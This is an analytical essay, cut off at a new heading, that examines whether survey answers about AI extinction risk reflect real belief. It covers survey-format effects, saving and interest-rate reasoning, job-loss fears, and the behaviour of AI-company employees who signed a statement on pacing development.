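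Most workers don't expect to lose their own jobs to AI. In YouGov's April survey, 36% of workers were concerned about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut because of AI. The figure was 35% in July 2023, so it has hardly changed while expectations for the country have become gloomier. Similarly, 61% of Americans thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Only 2% said they had already lost work or pay because of AI.

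Most Americans, then, expect AI to affect other people rather than themselves, even when the threat is job loss, which is familiar and easy to imagine. This supports Jain's suggestion that the danger still seems theoretical to voters. It also counts against explaining the gap purely by what is special about extinction, such as how frightening or hard to picture it is, because the much more ordinary threat of job loss produces a similar gap.

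## How much of the stated risk comes from the way surveys ask?

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran two online polls in the spring of 2023 that give opposite impressions of how likely Americans think extinction from AI is. In April respondents chose from a list of phrases, and an estimated 66% of the public thought extinction "not at all likely". In June respondents gave a percentage, and the public's estimated median answer was 15% and its mean 26%. The April questions covered the next 10 and 50 years, while the June question covered the period to 2100 and the June poll showed respondents a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. These differences probably raised the June answers somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between "not at all likely" and a median of 15%.

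Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, but enters 15% because the survey requires a number, has no reason to rethink their career or savings. So before asking why people don't act on their stated beliefs, we need to know how much of what they state comes from the way the survey asks.

### When "50" means "don't know"

In health surveys, suspiciously many people answered 50 when they estimated the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or smoking. In two studies by Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), this excess of 50s appeared when people could give any number, and it vanished when they chose from a scale with marked options. People who really put the risk at one half should have chosen 50 either way. The researchers concluded that some people write "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", which in conversation often means "I have no idea".

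Another possible reading is that some people move to a lower number because the scale includes it, since a printed scale hints at which answers are normal. A more direct method is to ask people what they meant. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. A pollster could cheaply add the same follow-up to a question about extinction.

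Fifty-fifty answers are hard to interpret. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, say that people use the number to express the phrase "fifty-fifty" without intending 50%. An analyst can't take all the 50s at face value, but can't delete them all either, since a few people do mean one half. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, therefore looked for a way to redistribute the excess 50s. Preventing these answers is easier. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, later compared answer formats. Answers in every format correlated with people's health and health behaviour, but visual scales seemed to do slightly better than an open question. People also liked a visual linear scale best, whether or not they were good with numbers.

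Surveys about AI often let respondents enter any number, which invites answers of 50%. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered this way, whereas the audience at the Harvard event chose from ranges, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes. The audience's median fell in the range from 40% to 60%, which could include both people who had no idea and people with a considered estimate of 45%. But marked options tend to remove the excess of 50s, so the Harvard figure is probably less affected than its closeness to 50% suggests.

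Answers of 50% that mean "don't know" can greatly inflate the average. Suppose 20% of respondents give this answer and the other 80% say 2%. The mean is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6%, and the median is 2%. The people who had no idea contribute 10 of the 11.6 points. A newspaper could use these data to report that the public sees a 12% chance of extinction, or that one person in five thinks extinction is at least as likely as not, even though nobody in the survey believes the chance is 12% or higher.

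The same sum shows that fifty-fifty answers can't fully explain the June 2023 poll. If everyone who had a view said 2%, half the public would have to say 50% to bring the mean up to 26%. But the poll's median was 15%, which that split would not produce. Many people must have chosen numbers in between, and those answers need a different explanation.

### Why percentages make small risks look bigger

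The most common answer in June 2023 was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of the public would have answered exactly zero. Most people answer in whole numbers, so 1 is the smallest answer they can give without calling extinction impossible. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 100,000 and answers in whole numbers must choose between 0%, which rules it out, and 1%, which is a thousand times too high. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that "1 in X" may be more useful for probabilities under 1%, because few people think in decimals of a percent.

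Errors near the bottom of the scale are also lopsided, because a respondent whose real estimate is 1% can err by only one point downwards but by 99 points upwards. If half of such people say 0% and half say 5%, their average is 2.5%, even though they all believe 1%. Careless answers therefore raise the average estimate of a small probability, and never lower it by much.

Asking people about AI risk may raise the risk they report. Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a long-known inconsistency in how people treat tiny probabilities. They ignore them in most situations but give one too much weight when asked to think about it. If that holds for AI, it would produce the gap between stated concern and behaviour. The same person would treat extinction as impossible for most of the year and as a serious possibility while answering the survey question, without having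 carefully considered either view.

People attach very different meanings to the same number. In interviews reported in *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, members of the public saw their own ten-year risk of breast or colon cancer. Nearly all of them thought it was low, in some cases only because the figure was at the bottom of the scale. When asked what would count as a high risk, they gave answers from 0.5% to 60%, and more than half were unclear about why they had picked their number. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on the 2022 forecasting tournament, recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI but, when pressed for the chance of human extinction, offered something like 15%.

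### Two per cent or one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the effect of answer formats on 912 college graduates recruited online as a comparison group for the tournament. When they first gave their estimates as plain percentages, their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger asked whether the institute had learned anything by recruiting experts.

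The researchers then surveyed the same group again, this time showing them a list of ten events with known probabilities. For example, a fair coin lands tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills about 1 person in 300,000 over a lifetime, and about 1 newborn in 10 million becomes president of the United States. With the list in front of them, respondents filled in the X in "a 1 in X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a plain percentage | Median as "1 in X", with reference events |
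|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. If we take the second answer literally, these graduates think AI is a hundred times less likely to wipe out humanity than lightning is to kill any one person. A risk that small would give them no reason to change jobs, so there would be no gap between their stated concern and their behavior to explain.

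The second format's list of rare events, however, may anchor people to tiny numbers. The institute checked this by removing the rarest events, and according to 80,000 Hours, several respondents were choosing the lowest probability they saw. Karger could not tell whether they were badly calibrated or were just trying to say that the risk was very low.

The "1 in X" wording may also push answers down. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%", so someone who wants to convey the same mild worry in both formats would choose a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format. This probably explains very little of a 600,000-fold drop. A few respondents might also have entered a huge number to signal a huge danger, although a bigger X means a smaller risk.

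The institute changed the wording and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. An experiment with four groups could separate the two effects by asking for estimates as percentages or as "1 in X", each with and without examples. A fifth group that saw only fairly common events, such as rolling a six, would help show whether the estimates rose again.

Reference events can make estimates more accurate, and they don't always lower them. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a bee or wasp sting kills someone in the United States. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then heard the figure for lightning and revised the guess to one in 70,000. The right answer is around one in 50,000. One person's good guess is weak evidence, but it can be checked because deaths from stings are counted. Karger said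 that in early results from a larger experiment on such questions, with a few hundred people so far, some formats produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others.

Both medians lie towards the low end of the range that people had in mind when they answered, but neither should be treated as what the public believes. The typical graduate probably thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely, with no particular number in mind. An economist who multiplied the 2% by the world's population to work out how much the public should want to spend on prevention would be using a number produced by the survey's answer format.

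### Picking causes from a list

Instead of asking for numbers, pollsters can ask people which threats are most likely to end humanity. Here too, the share of people who mention AI depends on how pollsters ask the question.

| Survey | What respondents did | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, United States, April 2023 | Picked the single likeliest cause | 4% | 42% | 8% |
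| Rethink Priorities, Britain, summer 2024 | Named three causes without a list | 9% | 42% | 37% |
| YouGov, United States, August 2025 | Picked up to three causes from a list | 16% | 55% | 26% |

The 4% comes from a question that allowed only one choice, so, like the figures for top political issues, it leaves out people who would have put AI second. That helps explain why it is so much lower than the results of a YouGov poll from the same month, cited by Rethink Priorities, in which 17% of Americans called it very likely that AI would cause human extinction and another 27% somewhat likely. The YouGov question also set no deadline. When Rethink Priorities gave respondents one, 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within ten.

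In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents could choose up to three causes, and AI came fifth, behind a meteor or asteroid at 22%. Comparing the three rows directly is risky because they come from different years and two countries. British figures allow a fairer comparison of prompted and unprompted answers. In its 2024 survey, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to fill three blank spaces with the things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9% of the public would name AI, compared with about 17% who had picked it from YouGov's British list in 2023. We would expect the unprompted figure to be higher, because people in that survey nearly always gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents chose about two. The unprompted figure was higher for climate change, at 58% without a list and 38% with one.

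Giving people a list roughly doubles the number who mention AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of extinction from AI until they see it written down, and then find it plausible, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. In the 2023 poll, it had tested for this embarrassment by asking people what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, slightly more than the 9% who said so themselves. The gap might mean that a few people were hiding their view, or just that people are bad at guessing what strangers think.

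The same organisation also questioned what "concerned" means. People who tell YouGov they are concerned about AI ending the human race may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they regularly worry about it. Rethink Priorities asked about the last of these more directly, as worry in daily life about the negative effects of AI. In April 2023, 72% said they worried only a little or not at all, and in June 68% did. These figures are consistent with how people behave. Part of the apparent gap between concern and behaviour comes from reading "concerned" as a report of emotion.

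### Random answers

Some people click through a survey without reading it, and their answers inflate the result most when the true share is small. Suppose a fraction r of respondents choose at random between "likely" and "unlikely", and a share t of the rest think extinction likely. The share answering "likely" will then be about (1 − r) × t + r/2. If 10% of the sample answers at random and 5% of attentive respondents think extinction likely, the published figure is 4.5% + 5% = 9.5%, nearly double the share among attentive respondents.

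YouGov's 2025 list gives a rough idea of how common careless answering is, because 3% of respondents chose a zombie apocalypse and 2% chose an alien invasion. If careless respondents spread their ticks evenly over the list, they added no more to AI's total than to the alien invasion's, so they can explain at most about 2 of AI's 16 percentage points. If each of them ticked two of the eleven named causes, at most about 11% of the sample answered at random, and fewer if some people sincerely worry about aliens.

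If that 11% answered a two-option question at random, they would add about 5.5 points to "likely". The correction is modest: the 27% of voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely would correspond to about 24% of those who were paying attention. Random answers also could not have created that poll's gap between calling extinction likely and choosing AI as an important issue. The voters who called extinction likely chose AI less than one time in eight, which is how often someone would choose it by ticking two issues at random from a list of 16, like the one Echelon Insights used.

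### Agreement bias and non-attitudes

Some respondents read the question but agree with it whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In a well-known American experiment from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some people whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. They asked others whether social conditions were more to blame than individuals, and about 57% agreed. Apparently, at least 16% of people would have agreed with both statements.

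Some people agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, which is a reason to discount AIPI's finding that 84% agreed there was a serious risk of losing control of AI. The same applies to the June 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, which asked about a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. It also asked whether people supported or opposed the statement, and the results were similar (58% and 22%). It varied the order of the answers, which guards against people who pick whichever comes first. To detect people who agree with everything, it would have had to show half of the sample a statement that AI should *not* be such a priority.

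In a follow-up study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers. Many of those who agreed just repeated that AI was a risk. They may have agreed out of habit or thought the point was obvious, and nobody formally analysed these comments. Those who disagreed had more to say, and much of it was not about whether AI could be deadly. The most common objection, from 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Another 22% said that AI was not a threat yet, and only 23% rejected the idea of extinction itself. So answers mixed belief with priority among those who disagreed too, and the 26% who disagreed include people who accept that there is some danger.

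People who neither agreed nor disagreed tended to say that they didn't know enough about the subject. Others who knew too little may have given an opinion anyway. The political scientist Philip Converse called opinions that people make up on the spot "non-attitudes". He studied a group of Americans who answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If people had been slowly changing their minds, their 1960 answers should have been closer to their 1958 answers than to their 1956 ones, but both earlier sets predicted the 1960 answers about equally well. That pattern fits a public in which some people have fixed views and many others answer as if at random.

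Converse's critics, notably Christopher Achen in 1975, replied that vague questions would produce the same instability among people who do have opinions. Both accounts are plausible for AI. In August 2025, 40% of Americans told YouGov that they understood the issues surrounding AI "not very much" or not at all, yet only 3% said they didn't know how positive or negative they felt about it, though a third chose the neutral option. And a question about "the end of the human race" with no date or cause is certainly vague. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that more work was needed to make sure its questions were not collecting "pseudo-opinions".

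A pollster would have to ask the same people the extinction question several times to find out how many of the answers are non-attitudes. Polls that draw a new sample each time can't show this. The share of Americans concerned about extinction was almost the same in April 2026 as in April 2023, but that could happen whether everyone kept the same opinion or millions became concerned while a similar number stopped being concerned.

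### What survives better questions

Faulty questions can explain why ordinary people give such high probabilities. Answers of 50% raise the average, whole-number percentages prevent nonzero estimates below 1%, and people who answer at random or tend to agree increase the share who say "likely". A large part of the public may therefore believe in the risk less strongly than their answers suggest, which would make the gap between their beliefs and conduct much smaller than the polls imply.

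Question wording and random answering explain the level of stated concern much better than they explain changes in it. YouGov's figure for concern about extinction rose from 36% to 45% between late 2024 and April 2026, though the question stayed the same. A constant amount of random answering can't produce a rise and would hide part of a real one. If 20% of respondents always answer at random, a ten-point increase among the others appears as eight points. Nor can the wording explain why concern has climbed among liberals since 2023 and stayed level among conservatives, who were asked the same question. Something outside the survey changed these answers. It may have been only recent headlines, which sway people more easily when they don't have settled views. The changes therefore show that respondents were reacting to events, but not how deeply they believed what they said.

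The estimates of trained forecasters are also hard to dismiss as products of the question format. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, so they were not limited to whole percentages. Participants in their tournament (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*) had to explain their probabilities to people who disagreed with them, which is difficult to do for a number that means "no idea". Their answers also moved far less than the graduates'. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI experts' median went from 6% in their first private forecasts to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' median had started at 0.5%.

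The estimates from superforecasters and experts are also uncertain. When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not yet tried the list of reference events on either group, so nobody knew how far their numbers would fall. Superforecasters earned their reputation on ordinary political questions, where events with a 30% chance happen often enough for someone to check the forecasts. Nobody can check in the same way whether a person can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance. But even if the experts' estimate is ten times too high, it would still leave a 0.3% chance that everyone dies by 2100. That is about a thousand times the lifetime risk of death by lightning, which people go indoors during storms to avoid.

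## What should a believer do differently, and what do people do?

Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone but carries on as before might be inconsistent, or they might have correctly noticed that the belief gives them little reason to change. To tell which, we need to know how much a sincere believer should change. That depends on how big the risk is in any one year and on whether the believer cares only about their own survival or about everyone's.

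### A 10% risk, one year at a time

Suppose someone thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. The annual hazard is the chance that this happens in a given year, if it has not already happened. If the hazard h is the same every year, humanity survives the decade with probability (1 − h)^10. Setting that equal to 0.9 gives h = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%.

An American of about 60 has roughly the same chance of dying within a year. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses death rates for 2023, the risk at that age is a little over 1% for men and a little under 1% for women. So a healthy 30-year-old who believes the 10% figure should expect to face about the same yearly risk over the next decade as a 60-year-old faces now. People of 60 know their risk and still go to work, book holidays and mend the roof. Many also write wills and buy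 life insurance, but these protect survivors and would be useless in an extinction.

### How much should the risk change saving?

Economists have a standard rule for how a household should spread its spending over time:

planned growth of consumption = (interest rate − impatience − hazard) / curvature of utility

The interest rate, after inflation, is the reward for waiting. Impatience is how much less people value an enjoyment just because it comes a year later. The hazard works like impatience, since money saved for a year that never comes is wasted. Curvature measures how fast extra spending loses value as people get richer. With a curvature of 2, a common assumption, doubling someone's spending cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter.

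Without the hazard, a household that faces an interest rate of 3% and has an impatience of 1% plans to let its spending grow by (3 − 1)/2 = 1% a year. With the hazard, it plans for growth of (3 − 1 − 1.05)/2, or just under 0.5%. If the household spends $60,000 a year, its planned increase for next year falls from $600 to about $285. Nobody could spot that difference of about $315 in a bank statement, because a single boiler repair costs more.

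A larger and often forgotten effect is that a household that wants less for later can spend more now. If it has 40 years ahead and expects the hazard to last ten years, it should raise its spending by about 4% at once, or some $2,600 a year, and from the tenth year on spend about 1% less than it had planned. This change is still hard to see in one household, but if saving rates vary between households with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a researcher could reliably detect a difference of 4 points by comparing roughly 600 believers with 600 other people. No survey seems to have asked a large sample for both their probability of extinction from AI and their actual savings.

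The 10% is also much higher than most experts' estimates. The next table converts some of the estimates from earlier sections into annual hazards, assuming the danger is the same every year.

| Stated risk | Annual hazard | Fall in planned growth of spending, with curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 (median superforecaster, 2022) | 0.005% | 0.002 points |
| 3% by 2100 (median AI expert in the same tournament) | 0.04% | 0.02 points |
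| 5% within 100 years (median AI researcher, 2023, including disempowerment) | 0.05% | 0.03 points |
| 10% within ten years | 1.05% | 0.5 points |
| 50% within ten years | 6.7% | 3.3 points |

A typical AI researcher who ignores the risk when choosing a pension is therefore making no significant mistake. Even if the risk is 10% per decade, humanity has a 73% chance of lasting another 30 years (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so a 35-year-old believer will probably need that pension and would be foolish to stop paying in. At 50% per decade, the chance is 12.5%, and stopping starts to make sense. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* relays a report in The Atlantic about a few people who have stopped, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Journalists write about these people because they are unusual, so the story doesn't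 show how many there are.

The decision to have children is harder to express as a formula, and there is even less survey evidence linking it to fear of extinction from AI. History suggests that a 10% risk would not deter most people from having children. In 1900, about one in ten American babies, or more, died before their first birthday, and people still had large families, though they also had less choice about it.

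### What is a vote worth?

Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, which is about right for a competitive state in an American presidential race. Suppose also that one candidate would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The vote adds 1/10,000,000 × 1/100, or one in a billion, to the voter's own chance of survival. US government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, and even at $10 million the voter's gain is worth only one cent.

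For someone who gives everyone's life equal weight, the same vote is worth a one-in-a-billion chance of survival for each of 8 billion people, or 8 expected lives. That is well worth an hour at the polling station, and it would justify weeks of knocking on doors. Most people fall somewhere between pure self-interest and equal concern for everyone. Someone who loves twenty other people as much as themselves would value the vote at 21 cents.

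The same reasoning applies to careers. A job that lowered the risk by one in a million would be worth $10 to a selfish employee and 8,000 expected lives to an impartial one. So we should expect selfish believers to do very little about the risk and impartial believers to do a great deal. How people who fear extinction ordinarily behave is therefore good evidence of how much they care about strangers, but much weaker evidence of what they believe.

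This explains why believers don't campaign or change jobs, but I think it does much less to explain why they vote on other issues. A voter already in the booth gives up almost nothing by choosing on AI instead of prices. Suppose one candidate's economic policy would save the voter's household $1,000. With a 1 in 10 million chance that the vote decides the election, that saving is worth a hundredth of a cent, compared with a whole cent for the one-point cut in extinction risk. Even a selfish voter should put AI first, if they believe the cut is real. The two issues would be worth the same only if the candidates differed by just a hundredth of a percentage point in their effect on extinction risk.

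A believer who votes on the cost of living must therefore think the candidates differ by less than that, or must not be applying the belief to the vote. The first is reasonable, because candidates have often said little about AI and it can be hard to tell whose policies would help. If a voter is only 60% sure which candidate is safer, and thinks a wrong choice would do as much harm as a right one would do good, the expected number of lives saved by the vote falls from 8 to 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 8 = 1.6. If the candidates are equally safe, it is zero.

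### Fear of nuclear war and saving

Economists tested the saving rule on an earlier threat of extinction. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) took the kind of equation economists use to explain how much Americans save and added a measure of how threatening nuclear war seemed, such as the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves closer to midnight when it judges the danger greater. Americans saved less in years when the threat seemed larger, as the rule predicts.

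The evidence is weak. It comes from one country over a few decades, when inflation, taxes, pensions and the age of the population also changed. Any of these could have affected saving at the same time as the clock moved.

Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993) avoided that problem by comparing individuals, using telephone surveys from April and October 1990, as the Cold War was ending. People who rated nuclear war as more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than drawing them down, and they planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. This held after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

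In 1990, people's answers to a survey question about catastrophe were correlated with how they handled money, which is evidence that such answers aren't always meaningless. But gloomy people may both fear war and manage money badly, and control questions can't fully measure gloom. People who had just lost savings might also have become more fearful about everything. And Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for 45 years by then, so their views were probably more settled than most people's views on AI are now.

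### What do investors believe?

If enough people expected AI to end the world, interest rates should show it. One household that wants to spend more today can borrow from another. A whole economy can't do that, because there is only so much to buy this year, so rates have to rise until people are willing to wait. Rearranging the saving rule gives

interest rate = impatience + hazard + curvature × expected growth

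With the numbers above and no hazard, the rate is 1 + 0 + 2 × 1 = 3%. If everyone believed in a hazard of 1.05%, the rate would rise to about 4%.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed this argument for AI. They point out that people who expect to be much richer soon also see less reason to save, so hope raises interest rates just as fear does. If expected growth rose from 1% to 3%, the rate in the example would go from 3% to 7%. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect either extinction or a boom, but low rates suggest that they expect neither. In 2023 the three economists concluded from rates at the time that investors did not expect either within about 30 years.

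It is hard to infer fear from interest rates for two main reasons. First, uncertainty makes people save more as a precaution, which lowers rates and could hide the effect of fear. Second, rates reflect people's beliefs roughly in proportion to their wealth. If the people who believe in the 1.05% hazard own a tenth of all wealth, the rate rises by about a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody could separate from the effects of inflation, government deficits and central banks. Economists also disagree about how closely interest rates follow growth. Using medium-term rates, Chow and colleagues found that the two rise together across countries, while several earlier studies that used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation found a weak or negative link.

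Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at changes in interest rates instead of their level. In the latest version, they tracked US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If each release made investors more afraid of extinction, or more hopeful about growth, yields should have risen. Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, they repeated the calculation for randomly chosen dates from the same years. They had also found falling yields in an earlier version, which covered only the releases of 2023 and 2024.

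Yields fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier. In the simplest model, with a curvature of 2, the average release either lowered investors' expected growth by 0.049 points a year or lowered the annual probability they gave to an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because the model multiplies growth by the curvature but not the probability. "Extreme outcome" covers both extinction and an abundance so complete that money stops mattering, because a bond is worthless in either case. Neither interpretation is consistent with investors becoming more afraid of extinction with each release.

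Other economists have proposed explanations for falling yields that don't require anyone to expect less growth. AI may enrich people who already save a lot, and who then buy more bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay co-written by the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, suggests that good news about AI may improve the US government's finances and so make its bonds safer. But Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download.

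I would be cautious about this evidence. If the effects lasted, thirty releases that each moved yields by a tenth of a percentage point would add up to three points, yet ten-year yields ended 2025 roughly where they had been in November 2022. Overlapping releases and other news could explain that, but a lasting change in beliefs should have some lasting effect on yields. Investors do seem to react to AI, but we can't yet tell from bond yields whether any of them are pricing in extinction.

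### Fear for one's own job

Job loss makes a useful comparison, because it is a danger from the same technology that people can do something about by themselves.

*How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) is based on a Federal Reserve survey of a panel of about 1,300 heads of American households, conducted in December 2024 and again in December 2025. In the second survey, about 10% of workers feared losing their own job to AI, though 60% expected layoffs or falling employment in their industry. The share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year had nearly doubled, from 11% to 21%. Workers who feared for their own jobs were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect this, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as income, age and whether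 people's saving had already been falling.

Standard economic theory predicts the opposite, that workers who expect to lose their jobs will save more. The most likely reason for the difference is that many worried workers were already short of money. In 2025, people who could no longer afford what they had bought the year before were 13 percentage points more likely to expect to save less, even if they had no fear of AI. So fear of AI was correlated with changed plans but may not have caused them. The survey also recorded what people expected to do, which they may not have done. Fear of extinction would also lead people to save less, so researchers studying that effect will need to ask about jobs too, or they could easily mistake one fear for the other.

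Workers also give high percentages when asked for them. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report a survey of about 25,000 Americans in which the average worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. In 2024, workers in another survey put the chance of losing their job for any reason in the next year at 13%. As in the extinction surveys, a minority with very high answers pulled the mean up, while 53% of those who don't use AI at work put the risk below 5%. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on job advertisements or layoffs so far. They did not measure what frightened workers do, but they cite earlier research in which people who feared layoffs changed their spending and their search for work.

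The clearest sign of changed behavior is a recent fall in enrollment in computer science programs at American universities. Choosing a degree has large consequences for the student. But we can't tell students' reasons from the enrollment figures, and a slump in hiring by technology companies would have put them off whatever its cause. Fewer foreign students may also explain part of the decline.

A student who expects AI to write most software can avoid the consequences by studying nursing, but switching wouldn't help if AI killed everyone, including nurses. The student can therefore hold both beliefs with equal conviction and act only on the first. This is what we would expect if the main obstacle to acting on a fear of extinction is the lack of anything useful to do.

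Just telling people that AI is coming soon isn't enough. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Menon and Zhang had American adults read about the rapid development of AI models. The readers then predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner, but their economic outlook and the policies they favored hardly changed. Reading a short text in a survey influences people less than watching an older sibling fail to find a programming job, so the result doesn't conflict with the fall in enrollment.

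Fear for a job can also push people to use AI even when they object to it. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* describes a 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina who feels she has to learn to use AI, even where it conflicts with her ethics, because she would otherwise fall behind in the job market. A person who refused alone would hurt their own job prospects without slowing AI down.

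### The people who build AI

Employees of AI companies describe their own position in similar terms. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that a group of them published in July, warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". On the first day 1,134 people signed, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By September there were roughly 1,400 signers, The Next Web reported.

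Most signers probably risked little. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the statement does not ask any company to slow down now, and quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause". *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports pacing AI as models get more capable, and that OpenAI helped with the statement's wording. OpenAI employees who signed were therefore hardly defying their employer. But 267 of the first-day signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, so some evidently saw a risk in signing.

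The statement shows that many insiders who are worried enough to want a way to slow AI development keep helping to develop it. A signature is not an estimate of extinction risk, since the statement never uses the word "extinction" and the signers include recruiters and account executives as well as researchers.

Their explanation is competition. Suppose two equal companies are racing, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If one slows down alone, the risk drops to 9% and that company falls behind. If both slow down, the risk drops to 5% and neither falls behind. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, a company could sincerely want both to slow down and still refuse to go first. It would then make sense for the company to ask the government for ways to check that every company follows the same rules and, from its own point of view, to keep building in the meantime.

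An individual employee has another reason to stay. If the company can quickly hire someone just as good, resigning hardly changes the risk, and may raise it slightly if the replacement is less careful. Moving to a safety team inside the company can avoid that problem. Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10%, works on alignment at Anthropic, so his job is consistent with his belief.

The same argument is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep a very good salary. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees at AI companies are generally more concerned about extinction than junior ones, according to The Next Web. Senior employees have the most influence over what their company does, which is a good reason to stay, but they also tend to own the most shares in it, so we can't tell from their staying which matters more to them.

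People who leave AI jobs give something up, so their choices are more informative. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic before any shares had vested. But we can't infer how common such choices are from a few well-known departures, or from Soares's pension. The growth in AI safety papers up to 2022 suggests that a fair number of people moved into the field, though new funding must explain some of that growth.

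Researchers could learn much more, with little work, by comparing the signers' later careers with those of their colleagues. The launch-day list has 867 names, most of these people have public employment records, and many have colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign. If the signers meant what they signed and saw something useful to do, a larger share of them than of those colleagues should have moved to safety work or left their jobs by the summer of 2027.

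## Does "you don't act like you believe it" refute the people who warn about AI?

Critics often use the behavior of people who warn about AI as an argument against the warning. Most versions share a structure:

1. The speaker says that AI may well kill everyone.
2. Anyone who believed that would do X.
3. The speaker does not do X.
4. So the speaker does not believe it.
5. If the people who give a warning don't believe it, the danger is small.
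6. So the danger from AI is small.

Whether the charge of insincerity in line 4 succeeds depends on what X is. Critics have suggested that people who believed their own warnings would bet against the stock market, refuse to build AI, demand drastic laws or commit violence.

The conclusion that the danger is small also depends on line 5, which critics rarely state and which is false as a general rule. A hypocrite's warning can be true, and people can act consistently on a false belief. *Making Sense of the Death Race* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) mentions the statistician Ronald Fisher, who disputed the evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer and smoked himself. His smoking was consistent with his mistaken view.

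Insincerity still matters because most people can't check the technical arguments and rely partly on what experts tell them. Someone who learns that an expert was insincere should stop giving weight to that expert's word, but would still have the arguments, the results of tests on AI systems and other people's warnings.

### Betting against the market

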